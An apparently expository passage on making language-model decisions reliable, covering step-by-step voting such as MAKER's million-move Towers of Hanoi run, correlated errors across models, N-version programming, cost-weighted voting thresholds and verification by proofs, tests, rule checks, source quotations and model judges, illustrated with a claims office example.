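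Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by another 99, so it allows a chain about 99 times as long at the same overall risk. This is why the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate for the whole chain of $s$ steps, then approximately

$$k \approx \frac{\ln(s/\delta)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}$$

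The accuracy of a single vote has a much larger effect on the number of votes needed. For the same million steps and about the same reliability, votes that are right 90 percent of the time need a lead of 9 and an average of 11 votes per step. At 60 percent, the lead is about 45 and the average is about 225 votes per step, and at 50 percent no lead is large enough.

Voting on small steps also takes much less compute than voting on whole solutions. At 99 percent accuracy per step, only 37 percent of 100-step attempts are free of error, and each attempt takes as much compute as 100 separate steps. Attempts at the full million steps would be entirely right about once in $10^{4577}$ tries, so a vote among such attempts would practically never include two correct solutions. Voting at every step removes an error before later steps build on it. Designers can also check every few steps and roll back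 when they find a mistake.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) puts this theory into practice with a system called MAKER. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

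MAKER calls the model separately for every vote on every move. Each call gives the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model must return one move and the resulting position. The calls contain no other history, so the model's own earlier mistakes cannot mislead it.

The researchers estimated error rates for several models on a sample of moves and calculated which would be cheapest for the full task. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. They calculated that a lead of three would be enough for a 95 percent chance of completing the puzzle. By the formula above, that requires an error rate below about 0.4 percent per vote, so the model had to exceed the 99 percent accuracy in the worked example.

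MAKER also discards suspicious answers before counting votes, namely those that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In the experiment, roughly 10 percent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread the position early on, then repeated the same arguments until it reached the token limit.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only the first three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each later round. Move 10,241 needed 18 rounds. In some samples for that move, the model treated the wrong end of a list as the top of the pile and chose disk 13 instead of disk 2. The right move eventually won, and extra samples drawn afterwards increased its lead.

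The errors were not fully independent even in this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If the errors had been independent, there would have been one or two such moves at most. There were many more when the software accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Discarding those answers instead removed some of these double errors.

The result is one successful run of a process that its designers expected to succeed 95 percent of the time. It shows that a small model can complete a very long task when voting is used. It is weaker evidence about the failure rate, which would take many more runs to measure.

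### Which decisions are like the puzzle

Several features of the Towers of Hanoi made the method work. The researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt and knew in advance what counted as one step. Each step had exactly one right answer under that strategy, so software could compare votes character by character. A short conventional program can generate every correct move, so the researchers could also measure the model's accuracy beforehand. Cognizant, whose AI laboratory led the work, describes MAKER as executing a known plan and treats planning and generating ideas as the next problem.

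Parts of a claims procedure are also small, predefined steps with exact answers, such as reading the total from an invoice, finding the date of the damage and matching a policy number. If the file is already in a database, an ordinary program can do these steps without voting. Voting is most useful when the information is in letters and scans that such a program cannot read reliably.

Whether a pipe burst because of frost or years of neglect is harder to settle by a vote. Two assessors may break the question into different steps, and two sound explanations will rarely match word for word. The office could reduce each answer to "frost" or "neglect" and count those, but the wrong answer might still be the more likely one. Judging a job applicant's suitability or diagnosing a patient raises the same difficulty. Voting also can't help if the scanner has read 400 as 4,000, because every run receives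 the same wrong figure.

Meyerson and colleagues first tried dropping the fixed plan in a smaller experiment. Agents split a multiplication problem into parts themselves and voted on both the split and the answers. As the researchers required more votes, the success rate reached 100 percent for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95 percent for pairs of six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has exact answers, so the experiment relaxes only one of the puzzle's conditions.

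In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the voting rule to a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces have to change places. They too supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, accepting a move once it led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 percent of attempts with 11 pieces a side, 16 percent with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-piece version takes only 195 moves.

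The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. If it is right 40 percent of the time on a move, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2 percent. The puzzle's length mattered less than whether it contained a move the model usually got wrong. With the same voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in all of its attempts with 14 pieces a side, none with 15 and 96 percent with 16.

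Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by asking for eight moves at a time and pooling predictions made from neighbouring positions. o4-mini often got a hard move right when it approached the move from an earlier position. The method raised its success rate with 13 pieces from 0 to 76 percent and used nearly five times as many tokens as simple voting.

Their test left out MAKER's filter for suspicious answers, which may have made a large difference. On two of o4-mini's hardest moves, the most common mistake was to drop a piece from a long row of the same colour, which left the board too short. MAKER's filter rejected any position that did not contain all 20 disks exactly once, and a similar count of the checkers would have rejected these wrong votes before they could win. If so, some of MAKER's success came from a simple check written for one puzzle rather than from voting. A claims office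 can write similar checks for dates and totals, but not for the cause of a burst pipe.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira et al., 2026) reports a much more ambitious result of 3.4 errors per million actions on business tasks involving invoices, customer-support tickets and contracts. That figure is the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing. The system, developed at the company Lyzr, splits a job into small actions and runs each one five times across several inexpensive models. Software then groups answers with similar meanings and chooses the answer with the largest group. If the vote is close, the system collects more answers, up to 13.

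The calculation assumes that each agent is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of five agents is wrong about 0.12 percent of the time. Patel and colleagues write that their error rates follow directly from the jury theorem's formula, and they do not report how many actions they tested. Their published rate of 3.4 errors per million is about one error in 300,000 actions, so confirming it would take a very large set of checked answers. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, rather than the published 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target.

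The formula also assumes that all 13 agents vote, but the system usually stops after five. Suppose it accepts a four-to-one result. Even if errors were independent, at least four of the five agents would be wrong on about 30 actions per million. If those agents gave the same wrong answer, as they must when there are only two options, the system would accept it without polling more agents.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of the argument. Patel and colleagues justify it by citing different random seeds and temperatures, which change the sampled output but do not remove a misconception present in every run of the model. Their own figures show that the errors are correlated. On a scale from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (agents always err together), they report 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 when the temperature varies and about 0.08 for models from different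 families.

They also derive a limit on the error rate when errors have correlation $\rho$:

$$(1-\rho)P + 0.05\rho$$

Here $P$ is the error rate if errors are independent. With 13 agents and a correlation of 0.08, the upper limit is about 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the proof no longer supports a claim of 3.4 per million. An algebra mistake leads the paper to conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Solving the same expression correctly for 13 agents gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

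If five agents each erred independently on 5 percent of actions, they would split three to two on about 2 percent of them. The system treated 11 percent as contested, which also suggests that some actions were much harder than others, as the office's unstable claims were.

One of the examples suggests a more modest use for the votes, which is to identify cases for a person to review. Five agents split three to two on whether a reported security vulnerability was "critical" or "high". Four more answers produced a six-to-three majority for "critical", and the initial split also prompted a person to review the case. Running each claim twice and referring the 32 whose answers differ uses disagreement in the same way.

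## Why errors that models share survive a vote

Voting removes an error only when most of the voters avoid it. The jury theorem assumes that voters err independently, meaning that when one voter is wrong on a case, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong on it. For two voters A and B,

$$P(\text{A and B both wrong}) = P(\text{A wrong}) \times P(\text{B wrong})$$

With three or more voters, the probabilities must multiply in this way for every group of them, not just for every pair.

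Suppose two models are each wrong on 50 of the claims office's 1,000 claims. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on the same claim in 2.5 cases on average. If they are wrong on the same 50 claims, adding the second model corrects none of the first model's errors.

Models from different vendors may not be independent, because the vendors may train them on much of the same text. Giving one model several prompts may leave its misconceptions in place. Even models that often disagree can share errors. If one model makes all 50 of another's errors and 150 more, the two disagree on 150 claims, but the first never corrects the second. Frequent agreement is also weak evidence that models share errors, since two independent models with 95 percent accuracy agree on about 90 percent of claims.

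### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Identical copies of a program contain identical bugs, so in the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and a voter picks the majority output. Some safety-critical systems compared two versions instead of taking a vote. On the Airbus A310, if the outputs of the two programs controlling the slats and flaps differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

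Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same bugs from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

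Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If programs this reliable had failed independently, the chance of that happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed on at most 1.5 per million.

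Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone would still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Avižienis and his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson responded that counting identical faults is the wrong measure. A voter compares outputs, and some of their programs had failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. They also found no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led study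 of 20 programs tested for it and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, even though one of the critics took part and the programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but their conclusion was narrow. They rejected independence for one problem and never claimed that multiple versions were useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

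Cost was another obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

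Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. This measure does not show how often two models are wrong on the same question, and for a choice between "pay" and "refuse" it would always be 100 percent, because only one option can be wrong.

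The same study simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random, used it to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.3 percent. Creel and Hellman worry about this kind of repeated rejection, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and correctly rejected.

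In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 four-option questions. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models share errors.

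The models' individual scores ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent and averaged about 75 percent, so the vote beat the average model by almost ten percentage points. The four best models scored higher than the vote, partly because it counted the weakest models' answers equally. Shared errors also lowered the vote's accuracy considerably, since a vote among 15 independent voters, each with 75 percent accuracy, would be right about 98 percent of the time.

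At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively "knows" the answer. Using the right answer would also require a way to tell which model gave it.

Some of the shared errors came from faults in the questions, which were the same for every model that voted. Two of the ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt left out, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

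Forecasts are weaker evidence of shared errors than they first appear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as "a single oracle with noise". But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the questions resolved "yes" and three forecasters each picked a random number between 25 and 75 percent, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.92, even though their forecasts were unrelated. It is more telling that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

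An organisation that can't rely on vendor names to find independent models could compare the models' text instead, but the choice of measure matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this on 38 models and ten benchmarks. Pairs whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning shared about as many benchmark errors as pairs whose answers differed least. A measure based on file compression worked better. If compressing two models' texts together saves a lot of space, the texts share many patterns. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much correlated failure as those that differed least, though still more than expected by chance.

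### How strongly the votes are correlated

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements for yes-or-no decisions. Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. About half the items were wrong, and the researchers had planted the errors in the maths solutions and programs. Each model voted on each item once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, giving 174,384 votes.

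Li and Hai describe the votes with a model that credit analysts use for loans that default together. Each voter $i$ has a hidden score

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

$W$ is a random quantity that all voters share on a given case, such as how misleading the case is, and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to voter $i$. Both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The voter is right if the score falls below a cutoff, chosen so that this happens with probability $p$. The latent correlation $\rho$ is 0 when voters err independently and 1 when equally accurate voters are always right or wrong together. If two voters are each right 80 percent of the time and $\rho$ is 0.6, both are wrong on about 10 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent if they err independently.

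Repeated votes by one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking a majority of three votes barely changed the results. For open-weight models (those anyone can download) from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families once Li and Hai adjusted for accuracy and task.

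These figures come from one-word verdicts given without reasoning first, which leave little room for chance to change the result. Li and Hai repeated part of the experiment with five models that reasoned before voting on claims and evidence. The correlation between runs of the same model fell to 0.80 (95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). Reasoning also seemed to reduce the correlation between different open-weight models, but it did not clearly do so between the eight commercial models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The commercial models' correlation on the misconceptions task was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.76 with it.

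The estimates are also rough. The method cannot measure a model that approves or rejects nearly everything, and Li and Hai had to adjust about three quarters of the correlation tables mathematically before they could use them.

### The limit on an infinite majority

If $\rho$ is above zero, adding voters cannot reduce the error rate to zero. With a very large number of voters, the individual parts $\varepsilon_i$ cancel out and only $W$ matters. When $W$ is high enough, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is wrong too. This happens when $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ exceeds the cutoff $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. An infinite majority is therefore wrong with probability

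$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the cutoff is 0.84 and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is 0.77, so their ratio is 1.09. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.09 about 14 percent of the time. One voter is wrong 20 percent of the time and a majority vote of three is wrong about 17 percent of the time, so the first two extra voters provide roughly half of the possible improvement.

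| Latent correlation | Where Li and Hai found it | Error of an infinite majority (each voter 80 percent accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nowhere typical (independent errors) | 0 percent |
| 0.24 | open-weight pairs from different families, 5th percentile | 4 percent |
| 0.6 | the same pairs, average | 14 percent |
| 0.85 | the same pairs, 95th percentile | 18 percent |
| 1 | repeated one-word votes by one model, median | 20 percent |

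The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, and that difficulty follows a bell curve. Difficulty does not follow a bell curve in the claims office. Its model is 95 percent accurate, and two runs are both wrong on 34 claims in 1,000, which corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.92. For these values the formula gives a limit of 4.3 percent, but the true limit is 3 percent, the share of claims that the model always gets wrong.

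Li and Hai also compared groups of three different models with groups of 25. The larger groups reduced the combined rate of wrong approvals and rejections by about 11 to 21 percent on three tasks. They did slightly worse on maths, probably because many of the small models were close to guessing.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

A simple majority treats approving a bad item and rejecting a good one as equally serious. A k-of-n rule can take their costs into account. Li and Hai choose $k$ to minimise

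$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\,P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad}), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\pi_B\,c_B}{\pi_G\,c_G}$$

Here $\pi_B$ and $\pi_G$ are the shares of bad and good items, $c_B$ is the loss from approving a bad item, and $c_G$ is the loss from rejecting a good one. Raising the threshold from $k$ to $k+1$ changes the decision only for items with exactly $k$ approvals. This is an improvement if approving those items causes a larger average loss than rejecting them.

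Suppose five independent voters assess insurance claims, each approving 80 percent of valid claims and 20 percent of invalid ones. Refusing a valid claim is as bad as paying an invalid one. Nine claims in ten are valid, so the odds that a claim is valid are 9 to 1 before anyone votes. Each approval multiplies the odds by 4 and each rejection divides them by 4. With two approvals and three rejections, the odds are still 9 to 4 in favour, but with one approval and four rejections they are about 7 to 1 against. The best rule is therefore to pay when at least two of the five voters approve. Requiring a majority would refuse too many valid claims.

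Suppose the same five voters review requests to delete customer records. Nine requests in ten are legitimate, and a wrongful deletion does 90 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, so a deletion should go ahead only if the odds that the request is legitimate are better than 90 to 1. Three approvals out of five give odds of 36 to 1, and four give odds of 576 to 1, so the best rule is to require at least four approvals.

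Li and Hai estimated each model's approval rates and the correlations between models on half of their items, chose thresholds, and tested them on the other half. They used five values of $\kappa$, from 0.25 to 4. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Thresholds chosen by weighing how serious each mistake is, but assuming the models were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account as well reduced it to 50.77. About 82 percent of the improvement came from weighing the mistakes, which requires only approval rates, the share of bad items and a judgement about how serious each mistake is.

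Cost-sensitive thresholds need voters that sometimes disagree. If three votes are always the same, requiring one of them gives the same result as requiring all three. When all the votes came from one model, the best thresholds reduced the loss by only 2 percent, compared with about 20 percent for groups containing different models.

### Slips and misjudgements

Repeated votes by one model barely helped in Li and Hai's tests, but they enabled MAKER to complete more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi. This is probably because the two tasks produced different kinds of error.

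A slip is a random error on a case that the model usually gets right, such as misreading a disk's position. A misjudgement is an error on a case where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so more runs will mostly repeat it. For example, a model that has learned a common misconception will keep approving it. MAKER's model had the rules and the strategy in its prompt, so nearly all of its errors were slips.

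In terms of the hidden score, slips come from $\varepsilon_i$ and misjudgements from $W$. Models can misjudge puzzles too, as o4-mini did on a few moves of Checkers Jumping, so the type of task is only a rough guide to the type of error. An organisation can learn more by running cases with known answers several times each and checking whether the errors recur in the same places or vary between runs.

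If the errors persist, a different model may help, provided it does not make the same misjudgements. In the experiment where models reasoned about claims and evidence, the correlation was 0.38 between different open-weight models and 0.80 between runs of the same model, although the two figures come from different sets of models. If each voter were 80 percent accurate, a majority vote among infinitely many voters would be wrong about 9 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.38 and about 17 percent at 0.80.

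### Are close votes the ones to check?

A shared error can produce a unanimous wrong answer, so an organisation that can check only some of its decisions may miss such errors if it starts with the closest votes. Starting there is sensible if voters err independently, since a five-to-four split looks less certain than a unanimous vote.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when a majority vote works better and when a verifier does. In their example, nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90 percent of cases, each worker has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. In the other 10 percent, they all rely on the same bad evidence, and each has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. A verifier that is wrong 2 percent of the time can replace the majority's answer with its own.

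Without any checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57 percent of cases. Checking every five-to-four and six-to-three split, which make up about 26 percent of cases, lowers the error rate to 7.93 percent. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06 percent.

The result reverses if bad evidence misleads each worker 90 percent of the time instead of 80. Checking close votes then leaves an error rate of 9.98 percent, and checking at random leaves 9.41 percent. Krishnamaneni and Kurni's formulas give the share of majority decisions that are wrong for each split:

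| Split of the nine votes | Bad evidence misleads 80 percent of workers | Bad evidence misleads 90 percent of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0 percent | 20.8 percent |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2 percent | 4.2 percent |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0 percent | 24.3 percent |

In the right-hand column, unanimous decisions are the least reliable. Bad evidence now makes all nine workers wrong 39 percent of the time, while good evidence makes all nine right only 13 percent of the time. Close votes are poor candidates for checking because most are six-to-three splits, which are nearly always right. The best plan is to check unanimous decisions first and five-to-four splits next, which lowers the error rate to 6.73 percent.

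Li and Hai found a similar effect in their theory. If votes are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, approval by all nine voters can be weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by eight.

The verifier's errors also matter. If bad evidence misleads 80 percent of the workers, and the verifier is always wrong when they have such evidence, checking every case leaves 11.80 percent of decisions wrong, slightly more than checking none.

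Krishnamaneni and Kurni used calculated rather than real votes, so their work shows that the reversal can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. To find out whether it happens in its own votes, an organisation has to check a random sample of decisions at every level of agreement, including unanimous ones.

Reviewers at the claims office should check the split votes first. When the office runs every claim through the model three times, the runs disagree on 48 claims, and the majority is wrong on about one in five of them. The runs agree on the other 952 claims and are wrong on only about one in 31. But those unanimous claims include about 31 of the 40 errors that remain after the vote, and a reviewer who sees only the disagreements will miss them.

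## Checking a decision before it takes effect

Comparing votes cannot reveal the claims office's unanimous mistakes. Verification tests a decision against a standard other than agreement, such as a proof, a set of tests, a written rule or the original documents. It can therefore stop an error that every run of the model would make, if the standard shows that the decision is wrong.

Standards differ in strength. A formal proof is the strongest, and a model's second look at its own answer is the weakest.

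### Proofs, tests and rules

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the statement follows from its assumptions, unless the checker has a bug. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracle verifiers, meaning that they never accept a wrong answer. But a checker cannot confirm that the formal statement covers what people care about. For example, a proof that payment software never pays more than the invoice total does not rule out paying the same invoice twice. Proofs also cannot settle questions about physical events, such as whether frost burst a pipe.

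An executable test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers. A pass shows that the program works on those inputs. Stroebl and colleagues looked at model-written programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests but failed a larger set. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs.

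A rule check compares a proposed action with written conditions. American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes one for agents that carry out transactions in several steps. Software sits between the agent and the systems that act on its requests, and keeps a record of completed steps. For each request, it checks that required earlier steps are complete, that the action belongs at this point, and that the agent has not exceeded a limit on repeats. If an agent tries to execute a transfer before the approval step, the software blocks the request and returns a message naming the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan or pass the case on.

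American Express presents this as a design and gives no error rates or named live system. The clearest record of a rule check in use is still MAKER's filter, which screened every vote in the million-move puzzle before counting it. The American Express design would reliably enforce the order of steps if its rules are complete. It would not check whether the approval was right, so a transfer for a wrongly approved claim would go through.

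### When the rule itself is wrong

All three kinds of check can miss a flaw in the rule itself, such as the office's 30-day deadline, which makes no exception for claimants in hospital. If a hospital patient reports a burst pipe on day 36 and the model refuses the claim, the refusal passes a rule check and any tests based on the rule. A proof that the software applies the rule to every possible claim would only guarantee that it also refuses other hospital patients who miss the deadline.

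Finding the fault requires a standard from outside the rule. If the 30 days in the insurance contract begin when the claimant is able to report the damage, comparing the rule with the contract reveals the mistake, and one correction fixes it for everyone. If the contract also sets a limit of 30 days without exception, the office has to ask what the deadline is for. It may exist so that an assessor can see the damage while it is fresh, in which case a neighbour's photograph from the first day might do as well. The office then has to decide what it ought to do, and a program can't settle that by checking the file.

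The office can still test its rules before relying on them. Staff could write down a few dozen cases whose right outcome they agree on and run the rules on all of them. The cases should include awkward ones, such as a claimant in hospital or a recent death in the family. This test finds only the exceptions staff thought of, so the office will learn about others when claimants object.

### Comparing a decision with its sources

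Comparing a decision with source records shows whether the facts behind it appear in the documents. A program can match an amount to an invoice or confirm that the plumber's report cited in a refusal is in the file, but it cannot check whether the report is true. The program has to use the original document, because a decision based on a faulty scan will match the scan.

Prose is harder to compare than numbers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 synthetic clinical questions. They gave the models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section. A model judge then decided whether the quotations alone supported everything in the claim.

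Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of the claims. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3 percent. Most of the claims that fell short were partially supported. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the attached quotation recommended the aspirin without giving a starting date.

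The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the sections Opus 5 had read. When the judge searched all of them, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent. Opus 5 had therefore invented only a minority of the unsupported details, but a doctor who trusts any claim with a real quotation beside it cannot tell which. The judge's verdicts on support seem fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its answers, and their agreement with it was 0.86 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

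Checking a quotation thus means first comparing the text exactly, which software does almost perfectly, and then judging the meaning, which software does less well. Zhang and colleagues add that even a fully supported claim can be clinically wrong, for instance because the guideline is out of date. The error is then in the standard rather than the check, as with the 30-day rule.

### Retrying until an answer passes

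When a verifier rejects an answer, the system can ask the model again. Suppose a model is right in 60 percent of attempts, and the verifier passes every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 first attempts, 60 are right and pass, 4 are wrong and pass, and 36 go back to the model. Every round of retries divides in the same proportions, so right answers make up $60/64$, or about 94 percent, of everything that passes. More retries produce more accepted answers but don't change that share.

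In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that an attempt is wrong, $p_a$ the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $p_r$ the chance that it rejects a right one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$q = \frac{\varepsilon\,p_a}{\varepsilon\,p_a + (1-\varepsilon)(1-p_r)}$$

Stroebl and colleagues established in 2024 that false acceptances limit accuracy in this way however much computing power the retries use. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a more general version that allows $t$ checks per answer, all of which must pass. The odds that an accepted answer is right are then

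$$\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1-p_r}{p_a}\right)^t$$

In the example, one check gives odds of 15 to 1 and two checks give 150 to 1, which raises the maximum share of accepted answers that are right from about 94 to 99.3 percent. The second check must make its mistakes independently of the first, so running the same tests twice does not count as a second check. The theorem also covers chains of steps. If about 94 percent of accepted answers are right at each step, a chain of ten steps is right from start to finish only 52 percent of the time.

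False alarms affect the ceiling less than false acceptances do, and mainly increase the number of attempts needed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, gives rates for two model verifiers on mathematics problems. The last two columns below show the formula's results for a model that is right 60 percent of the time.

| Verifier | Wrong answers it passes | Right answers it stops | Ceiling on accuracy | Attempts per accepted answer |
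|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 percent | 0 percent | 94 percent | 1.6 |
| Language model as verifier | 33.6 percent | 16.2 percent | 79 percent | 1.6 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised scoring model | 2.0 percent | 39.2 percent | 98 percent | 2.7 |

The specialised model wrongly blocks two in five correct answers, yet still has the highest potential performance. But *Checking the Checkers* notes that it was tested on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes naturally.

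The formula also assumes that every case is equally hard. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 programs for each task in a coding benchmark and found that the false acceptance rate rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks soon produced a correct program, so the later attempts went to hard tasks, where a wrong program was more likely to pass. If a false acceptance did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they examined. If the harm was great enough, it was better not to try at all. Zhao and colleagues found that the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also varied, so sharply between points in a chain of calculations that one average did not describe it.

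Retrying can't produce a correct decision for any of the office's 30 repeatable errors, because any decision that passes the verifier will still be wrong. If the verifier's verdict varies between runs, enough retries will get all 30 wrong decisions accepted. The office should therefore send a claim the verifier stops to a person or a different system, instead of letting the model retry until a decision passes.

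### A second model as judge

A separate model can assess questions that no written rule covers, such as whether an explanation of a burst pipe fits the photographs. Its approval shows only that another model found nothing wrong. This check is most useful when the second model has evidence that the first lacked. If both models see the same file and have learned from much of the same text, their errors tend to be correlated, so the second model's verdict adds little more than another vote would.

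*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. It took 5,003 questions that people had already judged, about essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and similar texts, and gave them to three inexpensive language models and two decision models, including Jev. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50.3 percent if their errors had been independent. This is surprising because the language models reason before answering and Jev does not.

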